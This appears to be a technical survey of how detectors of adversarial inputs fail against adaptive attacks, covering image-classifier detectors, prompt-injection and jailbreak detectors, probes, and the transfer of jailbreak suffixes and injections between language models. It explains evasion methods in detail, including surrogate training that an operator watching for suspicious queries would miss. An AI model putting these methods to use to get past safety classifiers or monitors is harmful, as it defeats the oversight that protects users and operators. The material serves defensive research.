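Suppose an ordinary input is at $(0, 0)$ and the attack works if it raises $x$ to at least 1. The value of $y$ doesn't affect the classifier. The detector calculates $0.8x + 0.6y$ and flags any input that scores above 0.5.

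An oblivious attacker makes the shortest change that fools the classifier, which is $(1, 0)$. It scores 0.8, so the detector flags it. Every attack of this kind fails, so a test that used only such attacks would give the detector a catch rate of 100%.

An adaptive attacker still needs $x = 1$, which adds 0.8 to the score, but can bring the score down to 0.5 by lowering $y$ to $-0.5$. The change $(1, -0.5)$ has length $\sqrt{1.25}$, or about 1.12, so evading the detector takes a change only 12% longer than before.

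Now give the detector different weights and keep the threshold at 0.5.

| Detector's score | Score of the oblivious attack | Shortest change that evades it | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.6x + 0.8y$ | 0.6 | $(1, -0.125)$ | 1.01 |
| $0.8x + 0.6y$ | 0.8 | $(1, -0.5)$ | 1.12 |
| $0.98x + 0.2y$ | 0.98 | $(1, -2.4)$ | 2.6 |
| $x$ | 1 | none | – |

All four detectors catch the oblivious attack every time, but an adaptive attacker can evade one of them with a change 1% longer and another only with a change 2.6 times as long. An adaptive attacker cannot evade the detector that measures $x$ alone, because the attack requires $x$ to be at least 1 and the detector flags anything above 0.5. How much an attacker gains by adapting depends on whether the detector measures something the attack requires.

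The detector's score for the oblivious attack rises down the table, but it reflects the difference only because the threshold is fixed. If the operator lowers the threshold for $0.8x + 0.6y$ to 0.3, the oblivious attack exceeds it by 0.5, slightly more than the 0.48 by which it exceeds the threshold for $0.98x + 0.2y$. The shortest evasion is still only 1.3 long, half the length needed against the other detector.

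Which of these detectors is secure depends on the attack budget, the maximum length of the attacker's change. With a budget of 2, $0.98x + 0.2y$ is secure, but with a budget of 3, only the detector that measures $x$ alone is.

The calculation is the same for real inputs with thousands of features, provided the detector adds up weighted features. The attacker combines the features that the attack doesn't need into the direction that lowers the detector's score fastest, and that direction plays the role of $y$.

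In *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2017) studied the "conserved features" of malicious PDF files, which are features an attacker can't change in isolation without breaking the file's malicious function. They retrained several detectors on simulated attacks that altered the detectors' feature lists directly. They then ran EvadeML, an attack program that inserts, deletes and swaps objects in real PDF files and runs the results in an isolated environment to check that they still do harm.

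Retraining gave too little protection to detectors that examine a file's structure. It became effective when Tong and colleagues stopped the simulated attacks from altering the conserved features, which a working attack has to keep. This probably helped because the detector had been training against impossible files, including ones that had lost the parts the attack needs. With the restriction, training could put more weight on the conserved features.

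An attack's requirements also depend on the attacker's tools. A feature counts as conserved if it cannot be changed on its own, but some attacks can still defeat conserved features, perhaps by changing other parts of the file at the same time. The retrained detectors also remained robust against these attacks, so they were not relying on the conserved features alone.

MELON has the same weakness as the detectors that give weight to $y$. It raises an alarm only if the planted tool call appears in both runs, but the attack needs the call to appear only in the original run.

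### The incidental marks of known attacks

Measuring what an attack needs works well, but detectors also measure other things, partly because of how developers train them. Training selects whatever features best separate the known attacks from the harmless examples. Some of these features are essential to the attacks, while others are incidental, such as a favourite phrase or file format. Because both kinds occur together in the training data, the training program can't distinguish them.

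The two-dimensional example shows how this happens. Harmless inputs cluster around $(0, 0)$ and the known attacks around $(1, 0.75)$, with the same amount of random spread in every direction. The attacks need the first coordinate to be 1, but the second is 0.75 only because of a habit of the people who made them. The best linear detector for these data has weights in the ratio 1 to 0.75, or 0.8 and 0.6 when scaled to unit length. It puts the centres of the two groups 1.25 apart, compared with 1 for a detector that measures $x$ alone. It is the better detector by the usual standards of machine learning, but an adaptive attacker can evade it with a change only 12% longer than the oblivious attacker's.

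Many known prompt injections tell the model to ignore its earlier instructions. Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, found that several injection detectors treat the word "ignore" as a sign of attack wherever it appears, even in a programmer's question about whether to ignore a warning. They identified such trigger words by comparing word frequencies in attacks and harmless prompts, then generated 339 harmless sentences that each contained one to three of them. None of the four open-source detectors they tested classified more than 60% of the sentences correctly, where random guessing would get 50%.

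These false alarms show that the word "ignore" has a large effect on the detectors' scores. An attacker can easily leave it out, because an injection does not need it. The false alarms do not prove that rewording an attack would get it past the detectors, which might have other grounds for flagging it.

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested a different kind of detector, called a probe. A probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations, the numbers the model calculates while processing a prompt. The probes were more than 98% accurate on test prompts from the same datasets as their training prompts, but they caught between 0% and 43% of the harmful requests in two unfamiliar collections.

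To test what the probes had learned, GPT-4o replaced the harmful part of each request with something innocent while keeping the grammar and length, so that a question about how to make a weapon became one about how to make bread. The probes wrongly flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless requests. When GPT-4o then rephrased the same innocent content, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. The probes were responding largely to how the requests in the training data were phrased. A naive Bayes classifier using only words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on the original test, so that test could not have revealed the problem.

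Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, tested probes on 18 datasets of attacks and harmless prompts. The usual test mixes the datasets, trains a probe on part of the mixture and tests it on the rest. Fomin instead held out one whole dataset at a time, training on the others and testing on the one held out. For probes on Llama-3.1-8B, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (the chance that a random attack gets a higher score than a random harmless prompt) was 0.996 in the usual test and 0.912 with whole datasets held out. On three other models, the drop was between 8 and 16.5 percentage points.

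The makeup of the datasets may partly explain the drop. Six contained only attacks and five contained only harmless prompts, so anything that identified one of these datasets also revealed whether the prompt was an attack. This was easy to exploit, since a separate classifier could identify a prompt's source dataset 96.6% of the time. However, the drop also appeared in datasets that mixed attacks with harmless prompts.

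Fomin also looked at the 50 most heavily weighted features in a more interpretable version of the detector. Depending on the model, 28% to 44% of them were shortcuts, meaning their weight fell by at least half or changed sign when one of the datasets was left out. Removing the 14 shortcuts found on Llama-3.1-8B changed the area under the curve by only 0.1 points, because other features made up for them, so Fomin does not claim that the shortcuts cause the drop. The experiment also does not test adaptive attacks, because nobody optimised the prompts in the left-out datasets against the detector. Those prompts got past it more often because they came from different sources, whereas an adaptive attacker would look for the differences that help prompts evade it.

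Incidental marks are difficult to remove, even for a defender who knows about them. Fomin tried seven standard remedies, including giving some examples more weight and removing the directions in the activations that best identified the dataset. The best remedy improved accuracy on the missing datasets by 0.7 points, while removing those directions reduced it by 1.75 points. The signs of an attack and of its source seem to overlap in the activations, so removing one removes some of the other. Li and Liu had more success with single words. They tested their detector on every entry in its vocabulary, one at a time, and added 1,000 harmless sentences containing the words it classified as attacks to its training data. The new detector made far fewer mistakes on sentences with trigger words, but this method can only find marks in a single word or part of a word.

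## Image detectors that caught unaimed attacks and missed aimed ones

The first thorough evidence that detectors fail against adaptive attacks came from image classifiers. In 2016 and 2017, seven papers proposed ten detectors of adversarial images, and in 2017 Carlini and Wagner defeated all ten. They used two datasets whose pictures are tiny by current standards, MNIST (70,000 grey handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (60,000 colour photographs). Seven of the detectors had no public code, so Carlini and Wagner rebuilt them from the published descriptions, and their versions may differ slightly from the originals.

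Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their designers reported, even against an oblivious attack, because Carlini and Wagner used a stronger attack algorithm. Against adaptive attacks, five added no robustness and three added a little. The attacker had to alter digits noticeably more to evade the other two, a density detector and the dropout detector, which switches off random parts of the network.

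Robustness here is the average distance an attack has to move an image to get a chosen wrong label and escape detection. The distance is the length of the change, as in the cosine formula.

### A classifier with an eleventh label

The digit classifier of Grosse and colleagues has an eleventh label for adversarial images. To build it, the defender trains an ordinary classifier, attacks it once for every training image, adds the resulting images to the training set under the eleventh label, and trains a new network on the enlarged set. This network acts as both classifier and detector.

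Carlini and Wagner first attacked the ordinary classifier, using test images that neither network had seen. The retrained network labelled 98.5% of the resulting images adversarial and gave about half of the rest the correct digit, so fewer than 1 attack in 100 worked. It also caught attacks that aimed for a particular wrong label, although its training examples had aimed for any wrong label.

The same algorithm always succeeded when run directly on the retrained network, and the mean length of the change rose only from 2.05 to 2.26. If that change were spread evenly over the 784 pixels of a digit, each pixel would shift by about 8% of the range from black to white, up from about 7%.

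The gain was probably so small because all the adversarial images in the training set came from attacks on the ordinary classifier. The network learned to recognise the kind of images those attacks produce. Its training did not include the images that an attack on the retrained network itself would produce, and many of these existed close to every digit.

### Joining the classifier and the detector

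Gong and colleagues proposed nearly the same defence with a separate detector, trained to tell ordinary digits from adversarial ones. It caught 98% of oblivious attacks. An adaptive attacker now has two networks to fool, while the attack algorithm expects a single list of scores, one per label. Carlini and Wagner combined the two networks into one function with an extra "adversarial" label. The joined function, $G$, keeps the classifier's score $Z_F(x)_j$ for each of the $N$ ordinary labels. If $Z_D(x)$ is the detector's score, which is positive when it flags the image, the extra label gets the score

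$$G_{\text{adv}}(x) = \bigl(1 + Z_D(x)\bigr)\,\max_{1\le j\le N} Z_F(x)_j$$

Suppose the classifier's highest score for an image is 12. The adversarial label gets 18 if the detector's score is 0.5 and 9 if it is −0.25, so it has the highest score only in the first case. As long as the classifier's highest score is positive, $G$ outputs the adversarial label exactly when the detector flags the image. An attack that makes $G$ output the target label has therefore fooled both networks.

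Plenty of other functions would give the same decisions, but many would be hard to optimise. The constant $c$ weighs the attack's loss against the size of the change, and its best value is roughly one divided by the steepness of that loss. If the steepness varies by a factor of thousands during the search, no single $c$ works well throughout.

Probabilities vary in this way. The standard formula for turning a detector's score into a probability has a slope of 0.25 where the score is 0 and about 0.000045 where it is 10, which is 5,500 times flatter. An image that the detector confidently flags starts on the flat part. A $c$ large enough to move it from there would swamp the distance term once the image reached the steep part, and the attack would no longer limit how much it changed the picture. Carlini and Wagner therefore built $G$ from raw scores, which makes it mostly linear. The dropout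 detector's score comes from probabilities, which is why the same construction worked poorly against it.

The joined function worked every time against Gong and colleagues' detector, with a mean change of 2.31. On CIFAR-10, evading either defence required changes less than 5% larger than fooling the classifier alone. A third detector, by Metzen and colleagues, takes the classifier's internal activations as input instead of the image. It had caught 99% of attacks by simple methods. The joined function defeated it too, although the mean change on CIFAR-10 rose by 34%, from 0.169 to 0.227. The altered photographs still looked the same as the originals.

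### Attacks through a copied defence

An attacker who lacks the detector's parameters cannot compute $G$ for the real system. In the earlier test, the attacker and defender each trained the Grosse defence on half of the digits. The attacker computed everything on their own copy, and 98% of the attacks also worked on the defender's. Their mean length was 5.3, compared with 5.1 for attacks transferred between two undefended networks.

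Both lengths are more than double what a direct attack needs, because the attacker must go well past the boundary on the copy to be reasonably sure of crossing the one on the target. Nearly all of that extra length would be needed even without the defence, which added only 0.2.

The copy was a far better surrogate than the bare classifier, because attacks built on the bare classifier almost never got through. The comparison is not entirely fair, since the attacks on the copy were also much larger, but in the two-dimensional example from the previous section, making an oblivious attack larger does not help. The attack in that example must raise $x$ to 1, and the detector flags any input for which $0.8x + 0.6y$ exceeds 0.5. The bare classifier depends only on $x$, so an attacker who wants more confidence leaves $y$ at 0 and pushes $x$ further, say to 1.5, which raises the detector's score from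 0.8 to 1.2.

Now suppose the attacker trains a copy of the detector on other data and gets a slightly different formula, $0.77x + 0.64y$. The shortest change that evades the copy is $(1, -0.42)$, but it scores 0.55 on the real detector, which narrowly catches it. If the attacker leaves some margin by aiming for a score of 0.4 on the copy, the change becomes $(1, -0.58)$. That scores 0.45 on the real detector and gets through, and it is only 3% longer than the best change an attacker with full access could make.

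So extra effort against the bare model can make an attack easier to detect, while extra effort against the copy helps it evade both the classifier and the detector. The copy's gradients only need to point in roughly the same direction as the real detector's, and those of two networks trained in the same way on similar data usually do. Uesato and colleagues similarly say that surrogates in general can be highly effective when optimised to match the target.

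A larger margin also helped attacks transfer between copies of the detector that reads activations. Attacks that only just fooled one copy fooled another 84% of the time. Raising the attacks' confidence increased this to 98%, but made the changes to the images 28% larger.

### Border pixels and typical digits

Hendrycks and Gimpel used principal component analysis to find a difference between ordinary and adversarial images. It writes each image as a weighted sum of fixed patterns, ordered from those that account for the most variation among the training images to those that account for the least. A digit image has 784 pixels, so there are 784 patterns. Adversarial digits have much larger weights on the last patterns than ordinary digits do, and a detector can use this to catch oblivious attacks.

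Carlini and Wagner traced the cause to the blank borders of MNIST images. Each digit is centred in a larger frame, so the pixels around the border are almost always exactly zero. The last 74 patterns consist mainly of these pixels and account for less than $10^{-30}$ of the variation. An attack that ignores this slightly changes the border pixels along with all the others, and so stands out. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10, whose photographs have no blank border.

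An attack does not need to change the border. Carlini and Wagner's attack changed only the early patterns and left the late ones intact, so the detector had nothing to measure. Bhagoji and colleagues had built a defence on the idea that this restriction would make attacks much harder, using a classifier that ignores all but the first few patterns. Keeping only 25 patterns made a simple network almost three times as hard to fool, but it was still easier to fool than nearly any undefended convolutional network (the standard design for images). Putting the same restriction in front of a convolutional network did not make it any harder to fool.

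Feinman and colleagues' density detector also failed, but on digits it made the attack somewhat harder. It works on $h(x)$, the output of the network's last hidden layer.

 For an image that the classifier labels $t$, the detector compares $h(x)$ with the same output for the training images $X_t$ that have that label:

$$\mathrm{KDE}(x) = \frac{1}{|X_t|}\sum_{s\in X_t}\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert h(x)-h(s)\rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

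The density is high when the image resembles many genuine examples of its label, and the detector flags images whose density is low. On CIFAR-10 the detector failed even against oblivious attacks, which don't try to evade it, because the adversarial image had a higher density than the original photograph 80% of the time. On MNIST it did catch oblivious attacks.

To evade it, Carlini and Wagner added a term to the attack's loss that penalises low density and falls to zero once the image is more typical than half of the training images. They first found an image that fooled the classifier, then adjusted it until the detector accepted it, using two stages so that each could have its own value of $c$. The attack worked, but the mean change rose from 2.05 to 3.81, a size at which people begin to notice something odd about the digits. To turn a 1 into a 7, an attacker now has to change the image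 until it sits among the genuine 7s, rather than stopping just past the border between the two classes. Keeping the training data secret didn't help, because an attacker who estimated the density from a separate 5% of the data succeeded with changes of the same size.

### A detector that knows what photographs look like

In 2017, Song and colleagues proposed a more ambitious version of the same idea using PixelCNN, a network that learns to predict each pixel of a photograph from the pixels before it and so can assign a probability to a whole image. They argued that adversarial images mostly have low probability, whatever the attack or target. If this were true of every attack, a detector could flag improbable images however they were made.

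Uesato and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, with changes of at most 8 levels out of 255 per pixel. PixelCNN uses an average of 3.02 bits per number to encode an ordinary test image, and more for a less probable image. They set the threshold at 4.68 bits per number, which flagged 1% of ordinary images. An image has 3,072 numbers, so one at the threshold takes about 5,100 more bits to encode than an average test image, and each extra bit halves its probability. The detector caught 99.7% of oblivious attacks because PixelCNN gave them such low probabilities.

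The adaptive attack minimised

$$J(x) + \lambda\, l(x)$$

where $J$ is the classifier's margin in favour of the correct label, $l$ is the number of bits PixelCNN needs, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. With the same threshold and the same 1% of false alarms, the detector caught none of the resulting images. They were even more probable, according to PixelCNN, than the photographs they came from.

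Evidently, some images near a real photograph are more probable than the photograph, and the classifier labels them differently. The oblivious attacks produced images with low probability because their algorithm was not designed to keep the probability high.

### Whether later detectors have done better

Image detectors have mostly missed attacks aimed at them. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues, 2021) attacked four detectors that nobody had yet broken. The figures below are for attacks that change each pixel by at most 1% of the brightness range, with the detection threshold set to flag 5% of ordinary images.

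| What the detector relies on | Attack success in the original paper | Success of the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Trapdoors planted in the classifier to lure attacks into recognisable patterns | 2% | 100% |
| Activations inside the classifier | at most 13% | 83% |
| Disagreement with a second classifier that sees a transformed image | at most 9% | 93% |
| Statistics of neighbouring pixels | 3% | 99% |

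With changes of up to 8 levels out of 255, all four attacks succeeded every time.

The attack avoids a weakness of objectives like $J + \lambda l$. If $\lambda$ is too high, the search can drive the detector's score far below the threshold while the classifier still gives the right label. Bryniarski and colleagues call this "perturbation waste", since the attacker has used up the permitted change on a condition that was already met. The best $\lambda$ can also shift during a search. Their attack therefore works at each step only on the condition that still fails.

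A second version also removes the part of each step that would disturb the other condition. In the two-dimensional example, the direction that fools the classifier is $(1, 0)$, which raises the detector's score by 0.8 per unit. Subtracting the part along the detector's gradient, $(0.8, 0.6)$, leaves $(0.36, -0.48)$. A step in that direction still raises $x$ but does not change the detector's score.

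*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) gives a general reason to doubt strong claims for detectors. Suppose a system accepts an image $x$ and labels it correctly, and for every altered version within a distance $\epsilon$ it either raises an alarm or still gives the correct label. Anyone could then use the system to build a classifier that withstands changes of up to $\epsilon/2$ without raising alarms. Given an altered image, the classifier uses the system's label if the system accepts the image. Otherwise it searches within $\epsilon/2$ of the altered image for one that the system accepts, and uses that label. The search must find something, because $x$ itself is in range. Whatever it finds is at most $\epsilon/2 + \epsilon/2 = \epsilon$ from $x$, so the label must be correct.

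Such a search would take far too long to run in practice, but the argument allows detectors to be compared with classifiers, which researchers have tested more thoroughly. One detector's reported results on CIFAR-10 implied a classifier with 75% accuracy against changes of length 1.45, when the best known classifier reached 30%. Tramèr checked 14 published detectors, and 12 of them, including those of Grosse and of Feinman, implied a classifier much better than the best available. This does not prove that any given detector fails. It could be an unnoticed breakthrough, or unlimited computing time could help more than it seems to. More likely, most of the papers had tested only fixed attacks and treated the results as if they covered every attack.

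Some later papers have repeated old omissions. According to *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation* (2025), the test set for AmI, a detector that a leading conference highlighted in 2018, contained only adversarial images, so it could not reveal false alarms. *VoteAlign* (2026) assumes an attacker with full access to the classifier, but its attacks optimise only for a wrong label, and the detector scores them afterwards. Other papers do run adaptive tests, such as *USAD* (2026), whose attack maximises the classifier's loss minus the detector's statistic. That objective has no adjustable weight between its two terms, so the attack may be prone to the waste that Bryniarski and colleagues describe.

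An adaptive test can be weak, as two papers from late 2026 seem to show. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) describes a detector built on a model that matches pictures with text. The detector records how strongly an image matches 70 general descriptions and looks for unusual patterns. On CIFAR-10, when attacks ignored the detector, it gave an attacked image a higher score than an ordinary one about 99% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When attacks took the detector into account, the figure fell to between 77% and 82%. An older method, which measures how far an image's features lie from those of ordinary images, still reached 74% under one of these adaptive attacks.

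A month later the same researchers attacked a simplified form of that older method on a different network, and the figure was 0.6%. The networks and other details differ, so the two results are not directly comparable. Still, a figure far below 50% means the attack made adversarial images look more ordinary than real ones, as a successful adaptive attack should. The October attacks were probably much weaker than the strongest possible, which may partly explain the 77% to 82%.

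*Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026), the November paper, also reports the best recent result for a detector. Its detector, called a verifier, adapts adversarial training, which means training a classifier on attacks against itself. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) names adversarial training as a defence that has held up, though it somewhat reduces accuracy on ordinary images. The verifier starts as a copy of the classifier. During training, an attack repeatedly searches for images that fool both the classifier and the current verifier, and the verifier learns to give them their original labels. In use, the system rejects an image if the verifier assigns too little probability to the classifier's answer.

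With changes of up to 8 levels per pixel and about 5% false alarms, adaptive attacks got past four standard detectors 97% to 100% of the time. They got past the verifier 51% to 57% of the time, depending on the set of images. Almost all of the improvement came from training on adaptive attacks, since attacks got past the verifier 99.8% of the time in a run without that training.

The protection depends heavily on the kind of change. When the limit applied to the total length of the change instead of to each pixel, attacks got past the verifier about 95% of the time on CIFAR-10 and on a set of photographed house numbers, but only 38% of the time on STL-10, a set of larger photographs. The verifier had trained only on changes limited pixel by pixel, which may partly explain the results, but the size of the limit also matters. The new limit was a total length of 3.0. Changing all 3,072 numbers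 of a CIFAR-10 image by 8 levels gives a length of 1.7, so the new limit was looser than that. STL-10 photographs normally have 96 by 96 pixels, and changing all their numbers by 8 levels gives a length of 5.2, so the new limit was tighter.

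## When attacks carry over from one model to another

When a picture built to fool one classifier also fools another, the picture is clearly what transferred. Researchers who study language models use "transfer" for several different things. An attacker might run GCG, a gradient-based word search, on one model and find a suffix, a short string of mostly meaningless text that makes the model answer a particular forbidden request. The attacker could then try to reuse the suffix, or the method that found it, in four ways.

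| What the attacker reuses | What is new | Access needed to the new target |
|---|---|---|
| The attack text | The model | None |
| The attack text | A defence added to the same model | None |
| The attack text | The request | None |
| The attack method | The model, the defence or both | Whatever the method uses, such as gradients or replies |

Reusing an attack text on a newly defended version of the same model is an oblivious attack, while rerunning an attack method on a new target is a direct attack and can be an adaptive one. Researchers call an attack text universal if it works on many requests.

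### Each kind of reuse can work without the others

Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, planted instructions in the emails, files and messages that a tool-using agent reads. They took 80 cases from AgentDojo, a benchmark MELON's designers also used, and ran GCG on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. They optimised either a separate text for each case or a single text on 18 cases, which they then wrapped around every planted instruction. On Qwen3-4B, the shared text succeeded in 24.1% of runs and the separate texts in 23.0%, so one text could serve for many requests. Both kinds succeeded in under 2% of runs on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

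In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024), Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues optimised images to make vision-language models, which take both pictures and text, answer harmful requests. The images also worked on requests they had not been optimised for, but hardly ever on other models.

An attack that transfers between undefended models can still fail against a defended one. In Carlini and Wagner's experiments on images of digits, attacks with large enough changes nearly always transferred between two undefended networks, but images built to attack the ordinary classifier almost never got past Grosse and colleagues' retrained version.

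An attack prompt can also fail on a model where the method that produced it would succeed if rerun. In *AnchorRep*, Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026) retrained five models so that each one's internal activations on harmful prompts looked less like those of another model. They tried 2,000 GCG prompts from 20 source models, and at most 1.1% worked on any retrained model. They also reran TAP, an attack in which one language model writes the attempts and another grades them, directly on the retrained models. On Llama-3-8B, TAP succeeded for 42% of requests, compared with 50% before the retraining. On Mistral-7B, TAP succeeded as often as before, but GCG's success rate fell by 36 points when it was also rerun.

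### Transferable suffixes since 2023

Zou and colleagues introduced GCG in 2023 and found that its suffixes also worked on commercial chatbots, even though the researchers had no access to those models' parameters. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues, 2026) says that suffixes optimised on the open models Vicuna and Guanaco succeeded over 85% of the time on GPT-3.5 and over 45% of the time on GPT-4 and Claude 1. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) cites a figure of around 24% from the GCG paper, for suffixes from a Vicuna model alone and with a different measure of harm. The reported rates vary, but they were high enough to worry the companies' customers and to make "transferable" part of the standard description of suffix attacks.

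Such suffixes succeed much less often on later commercial models. Hofer and colleagues took texts that had worked at least once on Qwen3-4B and tried them, unchanged, on seven other models. The figures show the share of runs that succeeded across 20 cases.

| Model | Separate text for each case | One text for all cases |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the source | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
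| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | under 2% | under 2% |

The target's model family mattered far more than its size. A Qwen model with nearly 60 times as many parameters was still much easier to attack than GPT-5-mini. The shared attack text was weaker on the source model but stronger on every other Qwen model, perhaps because a text that has to work in many cases relies less on the details of any one.

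Some of the drop on GPT-5 occurs because GPT-5 is hard to attack even directly. When Hofer and colleagues ran TAP directly against it, the best version succeeded in only 4.7% of runs, although it worked at least once in 30% of the cases. A transferred attack is unlikely to do well where a direct one does so badly. The comparison is rough because TAP and GCG are different methods. GCG needs the model's gradients, so nobody outside OpenAI can run it directly on GPT-5.

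*Trojan Hippo Bench* (2026) shows how much the system around a model can affect whether an attack carries over. It covers attacks that plant text in an agent's long-term memory, to take effect in a later session. Injections optimised on GPT-5-mini succeeded against that model 80%, 60% and 85% of the time, depending on the kind of memory. Used unchanged on GPT-5, they succeeded 70%, 35% and 0% of the time. The two models were the same in each case, so a measure of their similarity could not predict all three results. The 0% rate was for a memory tool called Mem0, probably because it needs more exact formatting.

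There is less evidence for models released in 2026. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) describes a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write injections against GPT-5.6-Terra. Its developers then tested it, without further training, on GPT-5.6-Sol, the most robust model in that family. Given ten attempts per case, it succeeded in 7.3% of cases. The rate was 16.7% for cases set on the software platform GitHub and 2.5% for those about daily life. The attacking model used what it had learned from Terra but wrote new injections for each case, so this differs slightly from reusing the same text.

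The 7.3% is a poor guide to how well the same training would work against Sol. An earlier version of the attacker started at 6.1% on Terra, and further training against Terra raised that to 45.0%. The developers could not afford to repeat the training on Sol, which costs much more to query.

Suffixes still transfer to older open models. Before retraining, 36% of Wertheizer and colleagues' transferred prompts succeeded against Mistral-7B. Cai and colleagues built a detector that relies on transfer. It first sends each prompt to a very small model, samples 20 replies, and blocks the prompt if too many of them are harmful. Jailbreaks written for models of 14 to 72 billion parameters often drew at least one harmful reply from models with as few as 125 million, whereas harmless prompts almost never did. But this comparison cannot separate the effect of the jailbreak from that of the harmful request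 inside it, which a small model with little safety training might have answered anyway. The detector also gives attackers a reason to look for jailbreaks that do not transfer.

### Shared features in the data

In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues proposed an explanation for why an attack built on one image classifier can work on another. According to the summary in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025), different models tend to learn similar "non-robust features", which leaves them open to the same attacks. A non-robust feature is a pattern that helps to predict the label but that a tiny change to the input can reverse.

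Suppose we have a set of cat and dog photographs, each made up of 3,072 numbers like a CIFAR-10 image. Each number is on average 2 brightness levels higher in the cats, and varies by about 50 levels from one photograph to the next, independently of the others. A single number barely helps to tell cats from dogs. But the sum of all 3,072 is on average 6,144 higher in the cats and varies by only about 2,770, so a classifier that uses the sum gets about 87% of photographs right. Raising every number in a dog photograph by 2 levels, which nobody would notice, gives it the sum of a typical cat. Any classifier trained on these photographs can improve its accuracy by using the sum, so the same change should fool them all.

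Gupta and colleagues' image experiment fits this account. They trained ten copies of ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, identical except for the random numbers that started the training, and optimised one change to the pixels that would push 20 images towards a chosen wrong label. The change worked about as well, or slightly less well, on copies not used in the optimisation. The copies also shared a design, so the experiment can't show that the data alone caused the attack to carry over.

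Shared training data explains the transfer of attacks between language models less well. Developers all train on much of the same internet text, so their models should share many weaknesses, yet attack suffixes from Qwen3-4B almost never work on GPT-5. Later safety training may have removed some of the shared weaknesses, but shared training data alone would not predict which ones survive.

Gradient alignment, the best predictor of transfer for small changes to images, probably also explains less for text. Hofer and colleagues replaced GCG's gradient-guided choice of words with random choices and kept everything else the same. On two of the benchmark's four groups of tasks, the random version succeeded in about 33% of runs and the standard one in about 25%. If the gradient helps so little on the source model, its alignment with another model's gradient is unlikely to determine whether the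 text transfers.

### Strength on the source and similarity between models

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, looked for measurements that predict transfer between language models. They applied 33 known jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests, which gave 10,329 prompts, and collected ten replies to each from 20 open models. Another model scored every reply from 0 to 1 for how helpful and harmful it was. A prompt's strength on a model is its average score over the ten replies, and its success is the highest of the ten scores, so one high-scoring reply is enough for a prompt to have high success.

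They measured the similarity of two models using 10,000 harmless prompts. Each model represents a prompt as a list of activations, and for each prompt they found the 100 others whose activations were closest. If $G$ and $G'$ are the sets of neighbouring pairs in the two models, the similarity is

$$\frac{|G\cap G'|}{|G\cup G'|}$$

A value of 0.28 means the models agree on 44 of the 100 neighbours on average, and 0.42 means they agree on 59.

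The more similar two models were, the better a prompt's strength on one predicted its success on the other. None of the very similar pairs had weak transfer, but some dissimilar pairs had strong transfer. Similarity may therefore be enough for transfer, but it isn't necessary. The relationship was stronger among models with at least 14 billion parameters. Angell and colleagues measured transfer with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which depends on whether the prompts are ranked correctly, so a pair of models could score well even if very few of the prompts worked on the second.

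Their other experiment is more useful to an attacker. They trained a surrogate to imitate the target's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions, and mixed in the surrogate's own refusals of harmful requests so that it would keep refusing them. They never sent the target a harmful request. In the largest of three such trials, with Gemma-2 27B as the target and Qwen-2.5 14B as the surrogate, the similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. In all three, prompts that were strong on the surrogate worked better on the target after the training than before, whether they were the known jailbreaks or new GCG suffixes optimised on the trained surrogate.

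An operator who watches for suspicious queries would miss this preparation, since every query is harmless. It is less certain that greater similarity is what improves transfer. Imitation changes a surrogate's answers as well as its activations, and similarity rose early in training and then levelled off, while transfer did not follow the same curve. Angell and colleagues suggest that this is because they measured similarity at only one layer. Training a small Llama model on a larger one's answers barely changed their similarity, which was probably high already.

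Wertheizer and colleagues endorse the similarity account, but their results are harder to reconcile with it. They measured similarity with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how a set of prompts relate to one another inside each model. The rank correlation between similarity and the success of transferred suffixes was 0.91 among pairs of models from the same family, but −0.34 among pairs from different families, where more similar pairs had somewhat less transfer. Models in one family share a developer, a vocabulary and much of their training, any of which might explain the 0.91. The measure fails for pairs from different families, which is what an attacker with an open surrogate and a commercial target usually has.

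The defence by Wertheizer and colleagues provides a further test because it deliberately reduces similarity. Its training objective includes one term that penalises similarity to the other model and several that encourage refusals or preserve ordinary behaviour. With all the terms, the retrained Mistral had a similarity of 0.28 on harmful prompts, and 1.1% of transferred attacks worked. Without the similarity term, the similarity was 0.58 and no transferred attacks worked, so the refusal terms were evidently enough to stop the transfer. The similarity term was still useful in a way its designers had not intended, because it limited needless refusals. The retrained model refused more borderline requests than the original Mistral did, by 4 percentage points with the term and 32 without it.

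### How hard a suffix pushes

Ball and colleagues looked at the suffix instead of the pair of models. Their starting point was a 2024 discovery by Arditi and colleagues. Subtract a model's average activations on harmless prompts from its average activations on harmful ones, and the result is a "refusal direction", $v$. Adding $v$ to the activations makes the model refuse harmless requests, and removing it makes the model answer harmful ones. If $a$ is the activation for a request on its own and $a_s$ the activation once the suffix is there, the suffix's push away from refusal is

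$$a\cdot v - a_s\cdot v$$

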